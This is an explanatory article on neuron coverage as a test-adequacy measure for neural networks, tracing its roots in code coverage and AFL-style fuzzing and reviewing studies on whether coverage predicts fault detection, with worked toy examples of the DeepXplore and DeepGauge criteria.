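# Neuron coverage: testing neural networks with methods from software fuzzing

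## What it means to test a program and a neural network

Neuron coverage measures how much of a neural network a set of test inputs has exercised. Researchers proposed it in 2017 by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. Coverage-guided fuzzing finds bugs in programs by randomly altering inputs and keeping the ones that reach code that no earlier input had reached. Several groups have since looked for mistakes in neural networks in much the same way, using neurons in place of code. "Fuzzing" here means searching for inputs on which a trained network fails, not testing the software libraries that networks run on or adding noise to a network's weights.

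Researchers disagree about how useful neuron coverage is. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing a few ideas from software testing and how they change when the program is a neural network.

### A short function and its tests

Nobody can run a program on every possible input. *Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, a general guide to software engineering, therefore defines testing as running a program on a finite set of cases picked from a usually infinite range of inputs. This set is called the test suite.

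The function below decodes text from a web address. In a web address, a plus sign stands for a space, and a percent sign followed by a two-digit code stands for certain other characters, such as `%2c` for a comma. The function is shortened from an example in *Code Coverage*, a chapter of the online textbook The Fuzzing Book.

```
def decode(s):
    t = ""
    i = 0
    while i < len(s):
        c = s[i]
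        if c == "+":
            c = " "
        elif c == "%":
            c = chr(int(s[i+1] + s[i+2], 16))
            i = i + 2
        t = t + c
        i = i + 1
    return t
```

The function reads the text one character at a time. It replaces a plus sign with a space. When it reaches a percent sign, it reads the next two characters, looks up the character they stand for and skips past them. It copies everything else unchanged. Most text contains no percent sign, so the lines under `elif` rarely run. A tester who tries only `hello` and `hello+world` never runs those lines and so can't find a mistake in them.

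A test suite has full statement coverage when every statement has run for at least one of its inputs. Full branch coverage also requires every decision in the code to have gone both ways. The single input `+%2c` runs every line of the function, but the `elif` test is never false, because the function never checks a character other than a plus or percent sign. Adding the input `a` gives full branch coverage. Statement coverage and branch coverage are examples of coverage criteria, which are rules that list the parts of a program and define when a test suite has exercised them.

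A test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault. If the programmer had typed an underscore where the blank should be, the function would return the wrong text for every plus sign without crashing, and a tester who watched only for crashes would miss the mistake. The means of deciding whether an output is wrong is called an oracle. Crashes are the easiest oracle to use because they require no knowledge of the right answer. Detecting wrong text requires a better oracle, and The Fuzzing Book suggests comparing the outputs of two versions of the same function, one in Python and one in C.

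Even with a good oracle, tests that reach full coverage can miss bugs. Together, the inputs `+%2c` and `a` take every branch of the function, and it handles both correctly. But it crashes on `100%` because it tries to read two characters after the percent sign and there are none. According to The Fuzzing Book, a run of at most a hundred random strings exposed this mistake in the original function, although none of the criteria commonly discussed in the testing literature would have.

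Random strings work well here because percent signs, though uncommon in ordinary text, are easy to generate by chance. Other branches are much harder to reach. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced neuron coverage, describes a program that misbehaves only when its input is exactly the hexadecimal number `0xdeadbeef`. Eight hexadecimal digits allow about 4.3 billion values, so random guessing is very unlikely to find the right one.

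### Failing inputs and the faults behind them

The text `100%` is a failing input, meaning one for which the program gives a wrong output or, in this case, no output. So are `50%`, `a%4`, and the infinitely many other texts that end too soon after a percent sign. They all fail because of one fault, a missing check on the length of the text. Once a programmer adds that check, none of these inputs will crash the function.

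*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) defines two crashing inputs as revealing the same bug if the same minimal fix stops both crashes. The researchers applied this definition to 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of cxxfilt, a utility that turns the names a C++ compiler generates back into readable ones. They ran each input on 812 versions from the program's development history and noted which code change stopped the crash. Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs. One bug caused 31,103 of the crashes, while another caused only 2.

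So the number of failing inputs can be a very poor guide to the number of faults. A tool may produce ten thousand more crashes than another without finding a new bug, and a single extra crash may be the only sign of a separate one. This evidence comes from one program. The paper does not establish whether other programs show the same lopsided pattern, though it notes that earlier fuzzing studies found similar distributions.

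### What a network computes

A neural network also takes an input and returns an output, but nobody writes down the rules by which it gets from one to the other. It consists of neurons arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Every neuron in a later layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together and adds a constant called the bias:

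u = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

In the hidden layers, the ones between input and output, the neuron then puts this sum through an activation function. One of the most popular is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum alone and replaces a negative one with zero:

v = max(0, u)

The number v is the neuron's activation for that input. In a network that classifies images, the last layer has one neuron for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one whose neuron has the largest activation.

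*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs and three neurons in its first hidden layer, and all biases are zero. The table below shows the values of the three neurons for the input (0, 1). Its last column is used later in the example.

| Neuron | Weights on the two inputs | Sum | Activation | Gradient with respect to the input |
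|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 and 1 | 1 | 1 | (4, 1) |
| Second | 0 and −2 | −2 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Third | −1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | (−1, 1) |

The weights come from training. The developer collects examples with known answers and chooses a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. An algorithm then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, and shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times, changing only the weights and not the examples.

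The same calculus can be applied to the input while the weights stay fixed. The gradient of a neuron's output with respect to the input is how fast the output rises or falls as each input number changes. For the first neuron in the table, this gradient is (4, 1), so raising the first input number from 0 to 0.1 raises the activation by 0.4. The second neuron's sum is well below zero, so small changes to the input leave its activation at zero, and its gradient is also zero.

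For neurons deeper in the network, one multiplies these effects along the connections and adds them up. The first neuron in the toy network's next layer has weights of 2, −7 and 1 for the three neurons above, so its sum is 2 × 1 − 7 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 3. Its gradient is 2 × (4, 1) + 1 × (−1, 1) = (7, 3). The second neuron contributes nothing to the gradient because it is off. Moving the first input number to 0.1 should therefore raise the sum by 0.7, and recomputing it by hand gives 3.7.

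This matters for testing because it can guide the search for inputs. With the program that fails only on `0xdeadbeef`, a tester can't tell whether one wrong guess is closer than another. With a network, as Pei and colleagues point out, a tester can compute the gradient and change an image step by step in the direction that raises a chosen neuron's output. But the gradient is accurate only near the current input, and following it may not lead to the input that produces the highest output.

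### When a network is wrong

A neural network rarely crashes. An image classifier returns one of its labels for any picture, so checking for crashes, the simplest oracle in software testing, is mostly useless. Instead, people usually label the inputs with the correct answers. Developers commonly split a labelled collection at random, train the network on one part and use the other as the test suite.

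Labeling inputs takes money and effort, and sometimes even an expert cannot label an input just by looking at it. Pei and colleagues give the example of a network that detects malicious software, where a security professional may have trouble telling whether a file is malicious without running it. A tester who wants to generate thousands of new inputs therefore needs a way to judge the network's answers without asking a person each time.

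One way to test a neural network is to use inputs very close to one whose label is already known. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the network gets it wrong. Huang and colleagues define it more exactly as an input x̂ within some small distance d of an input x on which the network and a human agree. The human would give x̂ the same label as x, but the network gives it a different one. In one of their illustrations, changing a single pixel in a picture of a green traffic light leads a network to classify it as red.

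In practice, testers use the distance d as the oracle instead of asking the human about x̂. They assume that such a small change cannot have altered the right answer. This assumption is safe for one pixel in a photograph, but it gets weaker as d grows, and it doesn't help with an input that resembles nothing in the labelled collection.

Deciding what counts as a fault is harder still. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) uses the ordinary engineering definition of a fault, the root cause of a failure. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, also treat faults as distinct root causes and consider a plain count of wrong answers highly misleading, for the same reason that a count of crashes is. They estimate the number of faults with a method from Aghababaeyan and colleagues. A separate image network turns each misclassified image into a list of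 features, a clustering algorithm groups images with similar features, and each group counts as one fault.

*TopoMap* (2025) reports a definition by Humbatova and colleagues that counts a shortcoming as a fault only if a human mistake during development or training caused it. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) warns that a wrong classification does not necessarily indicate a bug, since a statistical model cannot guarantee perfect accuracy.

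Two cases from Pei and colleagues show where these views differ. In one experiment, they trained a network on handwritten digits after relabelling 30% of the nines as ones. If a developer had done that by accident, nearly everyone would call the bad labels a fault. In their other case, which is hypothetical, a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars mistakes a clown for a car because of the red nose. The training data may have had too few clowns. It is much less clear whether that is someone's mistake or just the sort of error that any statistical model will sometimes make.

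The clustering method avoids the question of blame, but its clusters are hard to confirm with a fix. For cxxfilt, a fix showed which crashes belonged together. Retraining a network generally changes many weights at once, so it seldom corrects one group of errors without affecting others. Aghababaeyan and colleagues scored their clusters and also inspected them by eye, and concluded that the images in a cluster fail for a shared reason. That is reasonable evidence, but it is not the same as seeing a fix work. Any count of "faults found" in a network depends on how a fault is defined.

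### Code coverage of a neural network

A neural network runs as software, so a tester could measure how much of its code the test suite runs. Pei and colleagues tried this on fifteen networks, three for each of five kinds of input: handwritten digits, photographs, frames from a driving camera, PDF files and Android apps. The networks ranged in size from 52 to 94,059 neurons. For each network, they picked ten inputs at random from its test data and measured how many lines of the Python code ran. Every line ran for all fifteen networks, and for most of them a single input was enough.

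*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains why we should expect this. A basic neural network is a series of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every number in the result. The underlying code may have many branches, but many of them depend on the size of the matrices, which the network's design fixes, and hardly any depend on the values in a particular input. A picture of a face and a picture of a car therefore tend to run the same lines and take the same branches. The network distinguishes them through its weights, whereas `decode` distinguishes a plus sign from a percent sign in its code, where a coverage tool can detect the difference. Replacing every weight with a random number would erase everything the network had learned, but the same ten inputs would still run every line.

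Full code coverage is therefore almost no evidence of what a network has learned, and Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage instead. Neuron coverage ranged from 0.3% to 33.1% on the same ten inputs, with a fairly strict threshold for counting a neuron as active. They took the contrast with code coverage as clear evidence that neuron coverage is the better measure of how thorough a test is. The figures do show that neuron coverage can still rise when code coverage is already at its maximum. But the comparison did not count faults, so it doesn't show whether a test suite that raises neuron coverage finds more of them.

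## How coverage-guided fuzzing works and what coverage is worth in software

Researchers also disagree about whether higher coverage means more faults found in ordinary programs, where they have studied the question for much longer. Their results are the natural standard for judging neuron coverage. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a tool Michał Zalewski released in 2013, did much to popularize using coverage to search for bugs as well as to grade tests.

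### How AFL searches

A tester gives AFL a program and at least one sample input, known as a seed. AFL puts the seeds in a queue and then repeats the same steps until the tester stops it:

1. It takes an input from the queue and makes a small change to it.
2. It runs the program on the changed input and records which branches the program takes.
3. If the program crashes or hangs, AFL saves the input for the tester.
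4. If the program did something that it had not done in any earlier run, AFL adds the changed input to the queue. Otherwise it throws the input away.

According to AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, AFL's changes to an input are quite orderly at first. It flips the bits one after another, adds and subtracts small integers, and writes in values that often cause trouble, such as zero and the largest possible integer. It then moves on to random combinations of changes, including inserting and deleting bytes and joining pieces of two inputs from the queue. AFL makes almost no attempt to work out how a particular change would affect the program.

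Suppose the seed for the `decode` function is the word `make`. In ASCII, `k` differs by one bit from a plus sign, as `e` does from a percent sign. The seed has 32 bits, so AFL will try both `ma+e` and `mak%` within 32 runs. The program handles `ma+e` correctly, but it runs the line that turns a plus sign into a space, which it didn't run for `make`. AFL therefore keeps `ma+e` and will make further changes to it later. The input `mak%` fails for the same reason as `100%`.

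AFL normally tests compiled programs, and a version of `decode` written in C might not crash on `mak%`. It could read past the end of the text in memory and carry on. Testers therefore usually combine a fuzzer with a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to the compiled program and stops it when they detect an invalid memory access. The checker makes the oracle stricter, though it still can't detect a wrong character in the output.

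To record a run, AFL has the compiler insert a few instructions at every branch point. In simplified form they look like this:

```
here = 41027        # a random number, fixed at compile time
table[here XOR previous] += 1
previous = here / 2
```

The table has 65,536 counters. XOR combines the numbers of two places in the program bit by bit, so each counter stands for a transition from one place to the next. Without the halving in the last line, going from A to B would raise the same counter as going from B to A. Recording transitions gives AFL more information than recording places. For example, a run through A, B, C, D and E reaches the same places as a run through A, B, D, C and E, but makes different transitions.

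Two transitions can share a counter by chance, so AFL may overlook a new one. According to the whitepaper, such collisions affect 0.75% of transitions in a program with 1,000 branch points and 30% in one with 50,000.

AFL also tracks roughly how often each transition happens. It sorts the counts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. AFL adds an input to the queue if it causes a new transition or moves a known transition into a new bucket. `decode` runs its loop four times for the word `make` and five times for `maker`. Both counts fall in the same bucket, so AFL discards `maker`. It keeps `makeover`, which takes eight passes and falls in the next bucket. For a typical program, the queue grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs. Only 10–30% of them come from new transitions, and the rest come from changes in counts.

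Zalewski's AFL had its last release in 2020, and volunteers now maintain a successor called AFL++. Google runs AFL++ and two other fuzzers, libFuzzer and Honggfuzz, in OSS-Fuzz, a free testing service for open-source software. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017), in *OSS-Fuzz*, reported that after five months the service was trying 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects. By May 2025, it had found over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page.

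Google has not published a newer exact total. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, give only a rough figure of tens of thousands of bugs. They explain that Google still fuzzes, even though AI agents can now look for vulnerabilities by reading code, because those agents often report problems that do not exist and cost more to run constantly than most projects can afford. They put the false positive rate of OSS-Fuzz near zero.

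These totals leave little doubt that coverage-guided fuzzing finds bugs, but they don't show how much the coverage guidance helped, because nobody ran trillions of inputs without it for comparison.

### Guessing a four-byte value

The program that misbehaves only on `0xdeadbeef` shows when coverage helps a search and when it doesn't. The value has four bytes, each with 256 possibilities, so trying all 4.3 billion combinations at a thousand runs per second would take about 50 days.

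Now suppose that the program checks the bytes one at a time:

```
if s[0] == 0xde:
    if s[1] == 0xad:
        if s[2] == 0xbe:
            if s[3] == 0xef:
                crash()
```

A tester can start with four zero bytes and try every value of the first byte. Within 256 runs, one value will match and the program will take a branch it hasn't taken before. The tester keeps that input and tries every value of the second byte. Repeating this for all four bytes takes at most 1,024 runs, or about a second.

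Random changes are slower, but not by much. If each change picks one of the four bytes and one of the 256 values at random, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making the next match. The four matches then take an average of 1,024 runs each, or 4,096 in total, assuming that the fuzzer always works on its latest find.

The programmer could also have written the check as a single comparison of all 32 bits:

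```
if first_four_bytes(s) == 0xdeadbeef:
    crash()
```

Here an input that begins with `de ad be 00` has three of the four bytes right, but the program takes the same branch as it does for four zeros, so AFL detects no new coverage and discards the input. Coverage doesn't change until all four bytes are right, so the search is back to 4.3 billion possibilities.

There are several ways around this. A compiler can split the comparison into four one-byte comparisons without changing what the program does, and coverage then works as before. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* mentions two fuzzers, Steelix and Angora, that record how close a program comes to satisfying a condition. Other fuzzers use a symbolic executor, a program that works out from the code what input would satisfy the condition. A tester who suspects certain values matter can put them in a dictionary for AFL to insert into inputs.

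Both versions of the program contain the same fault, and a person reading the code would spot it equally fast in either. The difference is that one version splits a single very unlikely guess into several fairly likely ones. Coverage can guide a search only if inputs that reach new code tend to be closer to a failing input than the inputs the fuzzer discards. They often are, because programs commonly check their input in stages, but this isn't guaranteed.

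### Guidance and adequacy

AFL uses coverage as guidance, keeping the inputs that reach new coverage and changing them further. Testers also use coverage as a measure of adequacy, judging how good a finished test suite is by the coverage it reached. For example, a project might refuse new code unless its tests run 80% of the lines.

Coverage can usefully guide a fuzzer even when it is a misleading measure of test adequacy. Full branch coverage of `decode` did not expose the missing length check. But a fuzzer that kept `+%2c` because it reached new code would only have to delete the last character to get `+%2`, which crashes the function.

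AFL's documentation has the most direct comparison of fuzzing with and without guidance. AFL's developer ran it on GNU patch, a program that applies a list of changes to other files. He started from a dummy text file and varied only the rule for keeping an input. The blind run in the table kept no new inputs and lasted about as long as the guided runs.

| What the fuzzer kept | Transitions reached | Most advanced input generated |
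|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind) | 265 | First four bytes of a patch |
| Inputs that reached a new block of code | 1,130 | An almost valid patch |
| Inputs that made a new transition | 2,070 | A patch with one group of changes |
| Inputs that made a new transition or changed its bucket | 2,597 | A patch with four groups of changes |

Guided by coverage, AFL discovered much of a file format without being given a description of it. Its advantage over blind fuzzing was much smaller in a second experiment, which started from a valid patch file and allowed only simple, orderly changes. Blind fuzzing reached 1,409 transitions and AFL reached 2,040. A good seed apparently provides some of the benefit that otherwise comes from coverage guidance.

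These experiments are limited because they involve one program and AFL's developer ran them himself. They also mostly measure coverage, which the guided versions were designed to increase. The documentation gives crash counts only for the second experiment, where the full AFL method found one crash and the others found none, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

### Does a test suite with more coverage find more faults?

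There is much more evidence on adequacy. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew random subsets of 3, 10, 30, 100 and more tests from those each program's developers had written, with 1,000 subsets of each size, for a total of 31,000 test suites. They scored each suite by the share of mutants that made at least one of its tests fail. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate fault, such as a reversed condition.

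They compared scores with coverage using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It is 1 if the suite with more coverage always scores higher, −1 if that suite always scores lower, and around 0 if coverage doesn't help tell which suite is better. Across suites of all sizes, τ ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, which makes coverage look like an excellent measure.

But a suite of 1,000 tests runs more code than a suite of 10, and it also catches more mutants. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the suite. For Joda Time, a date and time library, it fell from at least 0.80 to practically zero.

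They also tried a second score, the share of mutants caught among those in code that the suite had run. This score is in some ways more revealing because it measures how thoroughly a suite tests the code it runs. The first score is bound to rise with coverage to some extent, since no suite can catch a mutant in a line it never runs. Among suites of the same size, the second score generally had a low correlation with coverage. For the database HSQLDB, the correlation was −0.35 even with suites of all sizes included, so suites that ran more code tended to test it less thoroughly.

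Inozemtseva and Holmes measured statement coverage, branch coverage, and a stricter criterion that requires every combination of the conditions within each decision. The suites ranked in nearly the same order under all three. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage is a useful sign that part of a program needs more tests, but that high coverage does not show that a suite is effective.

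Inozemtseva and Holmes's treatment of mutants is open to criticism. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can catch them. Finding these by hand takes too long, so the study excluded every mutant that the developers' full suite missed. For Apache POI this removed 35% of the mutants, some of which were probably detectable faults that the developers' tests were too weak to find.

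### The dispute over suite size

The more serious objection comes from Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), who argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that researchers should not hold suite size fixed in this way. Holmes co-wrote the paper, so it is partly a reply to his own earlier work. They point out that another 2014 study had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It looked at the existing test suites of 250 Java projects and found that, once coverage was known, adding project size as a stand-in for suite size did not improve predictions of how many mutants a suite would catch.

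Part of their argument is that, in practice, developers write a test to try out a new feature or reproduce a bug. They don't set out to write exactly 100 tests or pick them at random. The number of tests also means little in itself, since one test may run a few instructions and another millions.

The other part is statistical. Size and coverage rise together, so fixing the size also removes much of the variation in coverage. If all suites of 30 tests had the same coverage, their coverage couldn't correlate with anything. A weaker correlation at a fixed size therefore doesn't prove that size was the real cause. Developers may write more tests to get good coverage, and the larger suite would then be a result of aiming for coverage.

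Chen and colleagues also show that some correlations could never have been high. Suppose a study records only whether each suite found one particular fault. If a fraction p of the suites find it, and the coverage or mutant scores follow a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is

r = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

where z is the point on the standard normal curve with a fraction 1 − p of the distribution below it. The limit is about 0.8 when half the suites find the fault and 0.58 when 90% do. One fault in the Closure compiler shows how easily this happens. Of the 6,068 tests available, 23 expose it. A random tenth of the tests will include at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time, so a perfect measure would still look mediocre.

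This last point weakens a later study of mutants and real faults more than it weakens the study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who scored each suite against thousands of mutants at once. The low correlations they found at a fixed size still describe random suites fairly, but it is an open question how far they apply to the suites people build.

Chen and colleagues made a more realistic comparison using 231 real faults from Java programs. They went through the developers' tests in random order and added a test to the suite only if it covered something new. They repeated this 100 times for each fault and compared the resulting suites with randomly chosen suites of the same size. On average, the suites chosen for coverage were more likely to find the fault. Until no remaining test could add coverage, they also did at least as well as suites chosen to catch more mutants.

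However, when Chen and colleagues took suites that had found a fault and kept only enough tests to preserve coverage, many of the smaller suites no longer found it. When they instead kept enough tests to catch the same mutants, most of the smaller suites still found the fault. New coverage is therefore a decent reason to add a test, but full coverage is weak evidence that the remaining tests are unnecessary. I think the two studies are compatible on this point, since neither supports treating full coverage as proof of a good suite.

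Fuzzing code that no test has run before can expose bugs. In 2024, Google used a language model to write new fuzz targets, the short programs that connect a fuzzer to the code it tests. SC Media reported that this extended coverage by more than 370,000 lines in 272 projects and that Google found 26 bugs with the tool. One of them had been in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind most secure websites, for two decades, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. The number of newly covered lines did not indicate how many bugs there would be.

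### Can coverage tell which fuzzer is better?

Researchers who invent a new fuzzer have to show that it beats the old ones. Ideally they would count the bugs each fuzzer finds, but bugs are rare, so many count covered branches instead. They are again using coverage to measure the adequacy of a test suite, which here consists of every input the fuzzer generates.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* reviewed 32 papers that proposed improvements to fuzzing. Fourteen used code coverage to judge results, and only about a quarter counted bugs directly. The review found problems with the experiments in every paper, then tested whether those problems mattered by running new experiments that compared AFL with a research variant called AFLFast.

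Fuzzing is random, so a single run can be misleading. On one program, one run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800, but over 30 runs the medians were 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast. The seed mattered just as much. On the same program, AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs when it started from an empty file and only 24 when it started from a small valid one. AFL's own comparison of strategies on GNU patch calls for similar caution, because AFL's documentation reports one session for each strategy.

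Coverage also distorts bug counts when it is used to tell crashes apart. AFL calls a crash unique if the run includes a transition that no earlier crash had, or lacks one that all earlier crashes had. By this rule, AFL counted all the cxxfilt crashes as unique, although only a handful of bugs caused them.

In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) tested whether the fuzzer that covers the most code also finds the most bugs. They ran each of 10 fuzzers on each of 24 C programs 20 times, for 23 hours per run, which took about 13 years of processor time. They used real bugs, detected by AddressSanitizer. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports, which software grouped into 409 apparent bugs and two engineers reduced by hand to 235. No fuzzer found a bug in seven of the programs.

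As a fuzzer covered more code, it also found more bugs, and the correlation was very strong. But when Böhme and colleagues ranked the fuzzers on each program separately by coverage and by bugs found, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.38 after one hour and 0.49 after 23 hours. Even for pairs of fuzzers with statistically significant differences on both measures, the fuzzer that covered more code found fewer bugs on 10% to 15% of the programs.

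Both results can be true. A fuzzer that runs for another hour will cover more code and probably find more bugs, which is enough to produce a strong correlation. But two good fuzzers may end up with very similar coverage, and which one finds more bugs can then depend on which happened to try the right values in code that both had reached.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the bug counts. *In Bugs We Trust* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 2022 data by repeatedly splitting the programs into two random halves and ranking the fuzzers separately on each. Rankings by coverage agreed strongly between the halves, while rankings by bugs agreed only weakly. Coverage on one half predicted which fuzzers would find the most bugs on the other half better than bug counts did.

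They repeated the exercise with Magma, a collection of programs whose makers had inserted 138 known bugs for this purpose. The bug rankings were steadier there, and coverage predicted them about as well as other bug counts did. This makes coverage look considerably better than the 2022 study had suggested, at least for comparing fuzzers over a whole collection of programs. It doesn't much help a tester who wants to know whether a particular test suite has missed something in a single program.

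Neuron coverage should have to meet the same standard as code coverage, which is itself an imperfect measure of fault finding. A weak correlation with faults at a fixed suite size would not by itself make neuron coverage worse than code coverage. But selecting tests by code coverage does beat random selection on real faults, and an input that reaches new code is often a useful place to continue a search. Anyone who proposes neuron coverage for the same jobs needs to show at least these two benefits for networks.

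## How neuron coverage and its refinements are defined

A line of code either runs or doesn't, but a neuron computes a number for every input, so measuring neuron coverage requires deciding which numbers count as exercising the neuron. Pei and colleagues used a single threshold in 2017. By the end of 2018, other researchers had proposed about a dozen further criteria, which differ mainly in whether they apply to individual neurons, to the neurons of a layer together, or to connections between layers.

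### A network with three hidden neurons

A very small network is enough to show how the criteria differ. Its input is two numbers between 0 and 1, x₁ and x₂. The correct answer is "differ" if the numbers are more than 0.5 apart and "close" otherwise. The network has three hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

It answers "differ" when the score h₁ + h₂ + 0.6h₃ is greater than 0.5.

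The outputs of the first two neurons always add up to the distance between the numbers, so the fault is the weight of 0.6 on h₃. The network would be right every time if that weight were zero, which makes the fault unusually clear for a neural network.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Score | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | differ | differ |
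| B = (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | differ | differ |
| C = (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.24 | close | close |
| D = (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | differ | close |
| E = (0.9, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.64 | differ | close |
| F = (0.6, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | close | close |

D and E are failing inputs. The network handles the other four correctly.

### Neuron coverage and its threshold

Let N be the set of neurons, T the test suite, out(n, x) the output of neuron n for input x, and t the threshold. Neuron coverage is then

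NCov(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

where the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set. With a threshold of 0, the test suite A, B, C covers all three neurons without containing a failing input. D alone covers only h₃, one neuron in three, and exposes the fault. So a suite with full neuron coverage can miss a fault that a suite with much lower coverage finds, though an invented example can't show how often this happens in real networks.

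The formula printed in the DeepXplore paper differs slightly, counting a neuron only if its output exceeds the threshold for all inputs in T. Under that formula, the suite A, B, C would have zero coverage, since no neuron is on for all three, and adding a test could never raise coverage. This must be a slip, because Pei and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that one input is enough. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) also uses "at least one".

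Pei and colleagues chose neurons as the unit because they expected each neuron to learn its own features of the input. They tested this on LeNet-5, a network with 268 neurons that recognizes handwritten digits. On average, each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 45.9, so which neurons are active depends a good deal on what the image shows. The experiment did not examine whether the active neurons also indicate that the network will get the image wrong, which is what a tester wants to know.

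Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold, which the tester chooses. Usman and colleagues measured it for a smaller digit network, LeNet-1, using the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0, 62% at 0.2, 31% at 0.5 and 24% at 0.75. For ResNet20, a network that classifies small colour pictures, it was 99% at 0.5 and 14% at 0.75.

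In the three-neuron network, raising the threshold to 0.5 leaves inputs A, B and C covering only two of the three neurons, because C raises h₃ only to 0.4. A tester who then looked for an input to cover h₃ might find D and expose the fault. But the tester might instead find (0.8, 0.8), which also covers h₃ and which the network classifies correctly.

A single threshold is awkward when some layers produce much larger numbers than others. Where this was the case, Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's outputs to lie between 0 and 1:

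rescaled output = (out − min) / (max − min)

The minimum and maximum are taken over the layer's neurons for the current input. Scaling changes C's outputs from (0, 0, 0.4) to (0, 0, 1), so C covers h₃ at a threshold of 0.5 and the suite returns to full coverage. With raw activations, the suite covers only two of the three neurons at this threshold.

Rescaling gives the most active neuron in a layer the value 1, however weak its activation, unless all the neurons in the layer have the same output. Whether a neuron counts as covered therefore depends on the other neurons in its layer. For example, the inputs (0.3, 0) and (1, 0.7) both give h₁ an activation of 0.3. Rescaling changes this to 1 for the first input, because the other neurons are off, and to 0.43 for the second, because h₃ is at 0.7.

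Coverage figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Pei and colleagues reported 57.7% for LeNet-1 on the full MNIST test set with a threshold of 0.75, more than twice what Usman and colleagues found. The two groups used separately trained copies of the network, and may also have scaled the activations or counted the neurons differently.

### Dividing up the range of one neuron

With a threshold of 0, an activation of 0.01 counts the same as an activation of 100. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) proposed several criteria that make finer distinctions by comparing a neuron's activations with those it had on the training data. They run the network on all its training examples and record each neuron's lowest and highest outputs, lowₙ and highₙ. They expect a neuron's learned behavior to fall mostly between these two values.

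For **k-multisection coverage**, they divide this range into k equal sections and measure how many of them the test suite reaches:

KMNCov(T, k) = (total number of sections reached, over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

Suppose that k is 4 and that on the training data h₁ and h₂ ranged from 0 to 1 and h₃ from 0 to 0.6. The inputs A, B and C reach the lowest and highest sections of h₁ and h₂ and two sections of h₃, so they cover 6 of the 12 sections. Adding F raises this to 7, because it puts h₁ at 0.4, in a section that the other inputs did not reach.

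Adding the failing input E then leaves coverage unchanged. E gives h₁ an activation of 0.4, as F already did, h₂ an activation of 0, as A did, and h₃ an activation of 0.4, as C did. The network gives the right answer when only one of h₁ and h₃ is at 0.4, and fails when both are. Increasing k doesn't help, because k-multisection coverage records each neuron separately and only the combination is new.

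The size of the test suite also limits coverage under this criterion. One input can reach at most one section of each neuron, so m inputs can cover at most a fraction m/k of the sections. Ma and colleagues tested two large image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, on 5,000 photographs with k set to 10,000, so coverage could not have exceeded 50% whichever photographs they used. They measured 13.5% for VGG-19 and 22.8% for ResNet-50. The dispute over suite size in ordinary software testing therefore matters at least as much here.

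Ma and colleagues suspected that faults could also lie outside the range seen in training. Their **neuron boundary coverage** counts the neurons that a test suite pushes past either end:

NBCov(T) = (neurons pushed above highₙ + neurons pushed below lowₙ) / (2 × |N|)

**Strong neuron activation coverage** counts only the upper end:

SNACov(T) = (neurons pushed above highₙ) / |N|

They added it because research on interpreting networks had suggested that unusually active neurons may carry useful learned patterns.

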